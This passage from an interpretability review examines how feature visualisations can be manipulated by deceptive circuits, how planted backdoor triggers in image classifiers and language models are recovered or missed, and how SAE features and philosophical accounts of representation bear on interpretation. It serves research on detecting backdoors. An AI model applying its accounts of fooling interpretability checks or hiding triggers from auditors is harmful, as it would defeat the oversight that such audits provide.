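Geirhos and colleagues used a variant of this circuit to make the optimised images show any pattern they chose, including the Mona Lisa. Altering every unit in Inception-V1's last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Optimised images activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so a second method, which needs no classifier, adds units that stay inactive at the levels photographs produce. This gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly identical optimised images without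 changing its accuracy. Text optimisation may have a similar weakness, since GCG and EPO also often reach activations well above any found in a corpus.

Ordinary networks aren't built with such circuits, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified Inception-V1. For each class, they compared the activations from an optimised image with those from photographs, layer by layer. They scaled the similarity so that, on average, two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0. The optimised images scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third. In many of the earlier layers, photographs of cats were about as similar to optimised images of cats as to photographs of pizzas.

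Geirhos and colleagues conclude that images optimised to activate a feature do not explain how networks process natural images. Their check covers one optimisation method and only units in the last layer. Unnatural colours and textures could explain why the network processes the two kinds of image differently in its early layers. They less easily explain why the difference continues into middle layers that earlier work had described as responding to parts of objects.

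### What the theorem rules out

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a better optimiser would not solve the problem. Let $f$ give every image a value between 0 and 1, and suppose an ideal method returns the images with the highest and lowest values, along with those values. Someone who guesses the midpoint for every other image is never wrong by more than

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

By the theorem, no way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller maximum error, even if one knows that $f$ is a neural network, is monotonic, or is piecewise linear.

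A function's minimum and maximum determine its other values only under very strong assumptions, for example that the function is constant or a straight line in one variable. Suppose $f$ has its minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and its maximum of 1 at $x = 1$. It might stay near 0 until just before $x = 1$, or it might jump to nearly 1 just after $x = 0$. Its value at $x = 0.5$ could therefore be near 0 or near 1, so the safest guess is 0.5. A small known limit on how fast $f$ can change helps a little, because one can then tell whether its value for an image is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

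The theorem assumes that the researcher sees only the two extreme inputs, and it measures the error on the worst possible input. Researchers who study language models can run the network on as much ordinary text as they like, so they can see more than the extremes and estimate how often a description fails on such text. If a description correctly predicts a feature's behaviour on 300 randomly chosen texts, its error rate on texts of that kind is below 1% with about 95% confidence, since $0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$. This calculation needs no assumptions about the network, but it applies only to texts of that kind, and an error rate of 1% is still too high for a feature that is active on one token in 10,000.

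Geirhos and colleagues also recommend combining optimised images with dataset samples, although they cite work showing that a network's top samples can be manipulated too. For text, a deceptive circuit would have to distinguish optimised prompts from ordinary ones. That looks easy for gibberish, which Melamed and colleagues could identify from a few activations, and harder for fluent text. The layer-by-layer check would also work for text. One could test whether a generator's texts and corpus passages that activate the same feature produce similar activations in earlier layers.

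### Tests with planted triggers

Researchers can plant a trigger in a network and then check whether people find it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in an image classifier by training it on altered data. Four were small patches, four were styles that changed the whole image, and four were everyday objects. For example, the network labelled 31% of test images containing a fork as cicadas.

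Nine methods generated images meant to reveal the trigger that produces each planted label. Casper and colleagues showed the images to 1,000 people, who picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. People were right 47% of the time with the best method's images and 49% with the images from all nine methods together. The best method averaged 80% for object triggers and 51% for patches, but only 12% for styles, which is no better than guessing. Some images were misleading. Another method averaged 42% overall, but only 1% of the people who saw its images for the fork trigger chose the fork.

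The study also compared images drawn for the output unit for the planted label with images drawn for a set of inner neurons that strongly affect that unit. With one way of drawing the images, people were right 37% of the time for output units and 24% for inner neurons. With another, they were right 12% of the time for both. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network detects a trigger through several neurons together, each of which also responds to irrelevant things. That would make it hard to understand a behaviour by visualising features one at a time.

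Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that a competition the following year set a new record on the benchmark, although styles remained difficult. Two entries also correctly named all four of a further set of secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). Both compared the altered network with a normal one, which isn't possible for an ordinary feature because there is no version of the network without it. Another team found that simply maximising the output unit tended to produce the normal appearance of the class and hide the trigger.

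Passing these tests is probably easier than interpreting an ordinary feature, because planting tends to create a strong association and the participants chose from options that included the right answer. The multiple-choice format also makes the results hard to compare with MAEM's test on planted adapters, where the generated texts had to name the trigger.

### Triggers that work but nobody planted

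A search over text can find inputs that produce a planted behaviour without finding the planted trigger. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) analyses a 2023 competition whose organisers trained language models to write 100 target strings, each in response to any of ten triggers. The contestants knew the target strings and had to find the triggers for 80 of them.

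The winning team used GCG to find triggers that nearly always worked, scoring 0.987 out of 1 for how closely the model's output matched the target. But these triggers scored only 0.167 for similarity to the planted ones, about what random sentences of the same general kind would score (0.14–0.17). Small changes to the planted triggers could often make them work better. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the gap between the two scores casts doubt on whether such methods are reliable enough for auditing models.

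However, the network really does respond to the recovered triggers. The organisers' list contains only the triggers they trained it on, and it may have learned to respond to many others. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), a model trained with only the trigger "James Bond" also responded to "Jim Bond" and "James Bind", though less often. *UNICORN* (2023) found the same effect with images and attributes it to imprecise planting. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words chosen to differ from the planted trigger still set off harmful responses. Each working trigger is sufficient to produce the response, so the planted trigger isn't necessary.

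Recovered triggers are only sometimes close in meaning to the planted ones. In *TIJO* (2023), which studies models that answer questions about images, the search returned "horrifying" for the planted word "terrifying", but "nasa" for "stool". Someone who saw only "nasa" could not have guessed what else the model responds to.

Short triggers are now easier to recover exactly. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) searched for single tokens from the planted phrase "Tell me seriously". In five models, "seriously" was always among the top five candidates but never first, and the other candidates included "honest", "relief" and the Romanian word for "healthy". A researcher who didn't know the answer would have had little reason to choose "seriously". In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), a newer method recovered the whole phrase in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, and an older one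 did so in 7 to 19. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports a similar advantage. These results don't show that the competition would now be easy to win, because three tokens are much easier to search for than a sentence and the competition's models contained 1,000 triggers each.

A search can also find the right topic without finding an activating input. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a model whose trigger is obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the trigger, and the detection method ranked it second. That text, a question about the title of the fourth book, was a good clue, but it lacked the obsessive tone and would not have activated the trigger.

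### Detecting a pattern and using it

A feature can detect a pattern almost perfectly and still have little influence on the network's response to it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied the Gaperon language models, whose developers had trained them to change language after certain phrases. If an English prompt ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French, and a different phrase makes it continue in German.

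Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the models' activations and looked for features that were active on a trigger but not on ordinary text or requests for translation. For layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, they trained some SAEs on the models' ordinary training mix and others on a mix with extra examples of the triggers. With the extra examples, the best detector for each phrase had an F1 score of 1. With the ordinary mix, the main SAE design reached 0.946 for each phrase. Using this second group of SAEs, they steered features on prompts without a trigger. At best, this made the model switch to French 95% of the time, but to German only 7% of the time. When they switched off the candidate features on prompts with a trigger, French continuations fell by 38 percentage points and German ones by 2.

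The best detection and steering results may come from different SAEs. German also made up less than 1% of the models' training data, so the models may be worse at writing it. Even so, the F1 scores alone did not reveal this difference. The same was true of features read from attention and MLP outputs, which often detected triggers reliably but rarely changed the language when steered or switched off.

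Even a successful intervention on a feature doesn't prove that the network normally uses it. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample by Makelov and others, which can be illustrated with a simple case. Suppose the residual stream contains a number $c$ that is high on texts about France but that no later layer uses, and a number $d$ that is always zero in ordinary text but would affect later layers if it changed. A feature with the activation $c + d$ is then active on exactly the texts about France. Steering the feature raises both numbers, and the output changes because of $d$. Tests of the feature's inputs and of its effect both succeed, even though the unmodified network doesn't use the feature.

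Switching off a feature can also make it seem unused when the network does use it, because a second route through the network may produce the same answer. More convincing evidence would come from setting the feature to values that occur naturally and tracing the effect through the later features that are supposed to depend on it.

### Neat patterns in random networks

A feature can have a clear input pattern even when the network's weights are random, so the pattern alone does not show that the feature reflects something the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the activations, and had a language model describe the features. In many settings, these descriptions scored about as well on the fuzzing test as those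 for the trained models. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to nearly chance.

Random weights contain no knowledge of language, but they preserve differences between inputs. Suppose the input vector is a sum of a few items from a large set, $x = Dz$, where $z$ records which items are present and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

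$$Wx = (WD)\,z,$$

which is a sum of the same items along new directions. An SAE can find these directions and learn, for example, a feature for one particular token. The description of that feature would be correct, but it would describe the text and not anything the network had learned. Heap and colleagues also consider the possibility that random networks make their activations sparser than the input, and leave open which effect matters more.

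The random networks' features did differ in one respect. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activation over tokens,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that is active on a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that is equally active on many tokens has a high entropy. In the trained models, the entropy rose with depth. In the random ones, it was generally lower and didn't rise, so their features remained mostly detectors of one or a few tokens.

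A neat pattern is therefore stronger evidence that a feature reflects learning if random networks rarely produce one like it. Suppose 80% of learned features and 75% of features from random networks have a clear description. Finding a clear description then multiplies the odds that the feature reflects learning by only $0.80/0.75 \approx 1.07$. If 10% of learned features but only 0.5% of random ones respond to repeated sequences, finding that pattern multiplies the odds by 20. (All four percentages are invented.) Heap and colleagues' result doesn't affect the claims about sufficiency and necessity, because a random feature for the token "receptor" does activate on "receptor". They also don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

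The SAE itself can also produce neat patterns. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained Gemma model but fixed parts of the SAE at random values or kept them close to random. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a separate experiment on artificial data with 3,200 known directions, three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent.

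Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They argue that if activations are sparse sums of fixed underlying features, larger SAEs should keep the features that smaller ones find and add rarer ones. They trained SAEs of many sizes on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26–59% of their features.

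Many SAE features recur across training runs, so they are not arbitrary products of one run. But this stability doesn't show that the network uses them, since it could come from regularities in the text, which a random network would also preserve. Repeating the comparison on random networks would show how much of the stability depends on what the model learned.

### Features that make sense only within a computation

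Some features may be hard to understand from their inputs even if the search finds every input that activates them. A network that adds numbers might have a feature for carrying a one from the units column to the tens. It would be active on 27 + 15 and 38 + 44, but not on 21 + 15 or 32 + 44. The activating sums would look random to someone who had never learned column addition. The output wouldn't help much either, because no particular token is always more likely when the feature is active. The carry makes the tens digit 4 in the first sum and 8 in the second.

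The inputs that activate a feature representing the carry in addition all have units digits that add up to at least ten. This property is interesting only because of what the network does next. To recognise the carry, a researcher would have to look at the features that calculate it and the ones that use it. A test of whether someone can interpret each feature from its examples alone would probably count this one as uninterpretable, although its role in the computation is simple.

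A network may also use one feature in several computations. Its strongest activations across a corpus might then suggest a specialised meaning, even though it does something more general in a particular computation. Nobody knows how many features are like this. The features for repeated sequences that Hoang and colleagues studied are a partial example. Their effect on the output depends on the prompt, but their inputs have an obvious description.

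### The disjunction problem

A feature that responds to two kinds of input might represent only one of them and respond to the other in error, or it might represent "either one". Philosophers call the problem of telling which is the case the disjunction problem. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Jerry Fodor made it a central objection to simple causal theories of representation.

According to the simplest causal theory, a mental state represents whatever reliably causes it. But a horse on a dark night can make someone think "cow". Under this theory, the thought would mean "cow or horse on a dark night", so it would be correct. The theory therefore makes error impossible, and a state that can never be wrong hardly seems to represent anything.

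The same problem arises with the model trained on "James Bond". If a feature in it activates on both "James Bond" and "Jim Bond", one could call the second activation a mistake or say that the feature represents names like "James Bond". A list of activating inputs can't settle this, however long it is. Researchers often avoid the question by choosing a cutoff, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but the cutoff is their choice and not a fact about what the feature represents.

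Fodor's solution was that some causes depend on others. Horses cause "cow" thoughts only because cows do. If cows didn't cause these thoughts, horses wouldn't either, but cows would still cause them if horses didn't. The thought therefore represents cows. One could try something similar on a network by training it to stop responding to "James Bond" and checking whether it also stops responding to "Jim Bond", then doing the reverse. This test would be rough, because such training can't remove one link without changing anything else. If a neuron responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests, presumably neither response depends on the other, so the neuron would represent "either one" after all.

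### What the rest of the network uses the feature for

Ruth Millikan, another philosopher, gave a different answer in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and later work. She looked at the systems that use a state, which she called its consumers. Flies and small dark pellets cause the same state in a frog's brain, and the frog snaps at both. But snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food to catch, so on her account the state represents food, and the frog is mistaken about the pellet.

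In a neural network, the consumers are the later layers, and training takes the place of natural selection. On this account, a feature would represent the condition under which its effect on later layers lowered the training loss. In a one-layer model, the only consumer of an MLP feature is the output matrix, so this account leads to nostalgebraist's output-direction reading, while the causal account leads to the detector reading.

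The causal account suggests that the "the" feature in materials science text represents the word "the" in such text, while the consumer-based account suggests that it represents the start of a noun phrase about materials science. Activations on " each" are therefore either errors or part of a disjunction ("the" or " each") under the causal account, but they are correct under the consumer-based account whenever a suitable noun phrase follows. The consumer-based account also gives a way to measure errors, since an activation is mistaken if the tokens it promotes are no more likely in that context than the rest of the model predicts.

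The accounts also differ on other features. Shone and Dunlap's Llama neuron responds to a password cracker and to the author of the fourth Gospel, both named John. On the causal account, its content is a strange disjunction of the two, while on the consumer-based account it represents that the name "John" is relevant. Goel and colleagues' two features for "green" have similar inputs, so they have roughly the same content on the causal account. But later layers use one to name the colour and the other to produce its hexadecimal code, so their contents differ on the consumer-based account. On that account, activating inputs alone cannot establish what either feature represents.

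The consumer-based account has its own indeterminacy. Fodor objected that if flies were the only small dark moving things in the frog's environment, natural selection could not have favoured detecting flies over detecting small dark moving things. The same problem arises in training. If every materials science text in the corpus were a preprint, the loss could not determine whether a feature represents materials science or materials science preprints. Running the network on a materials science textbook would show how the feature responds, but not whether that response was correct.

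The account is also harder to apply to SAE features than to neurons. The SAE is trained after the network, so an SAE feature has a function in Millikan's sense only if the network's later layers use its direction. In Heap and colleagues' random networks, no layer had been trained to use any direction. A feature there that activates on one token represents that token under the simplest causal theory, but represents nothing under the consumer-based one.
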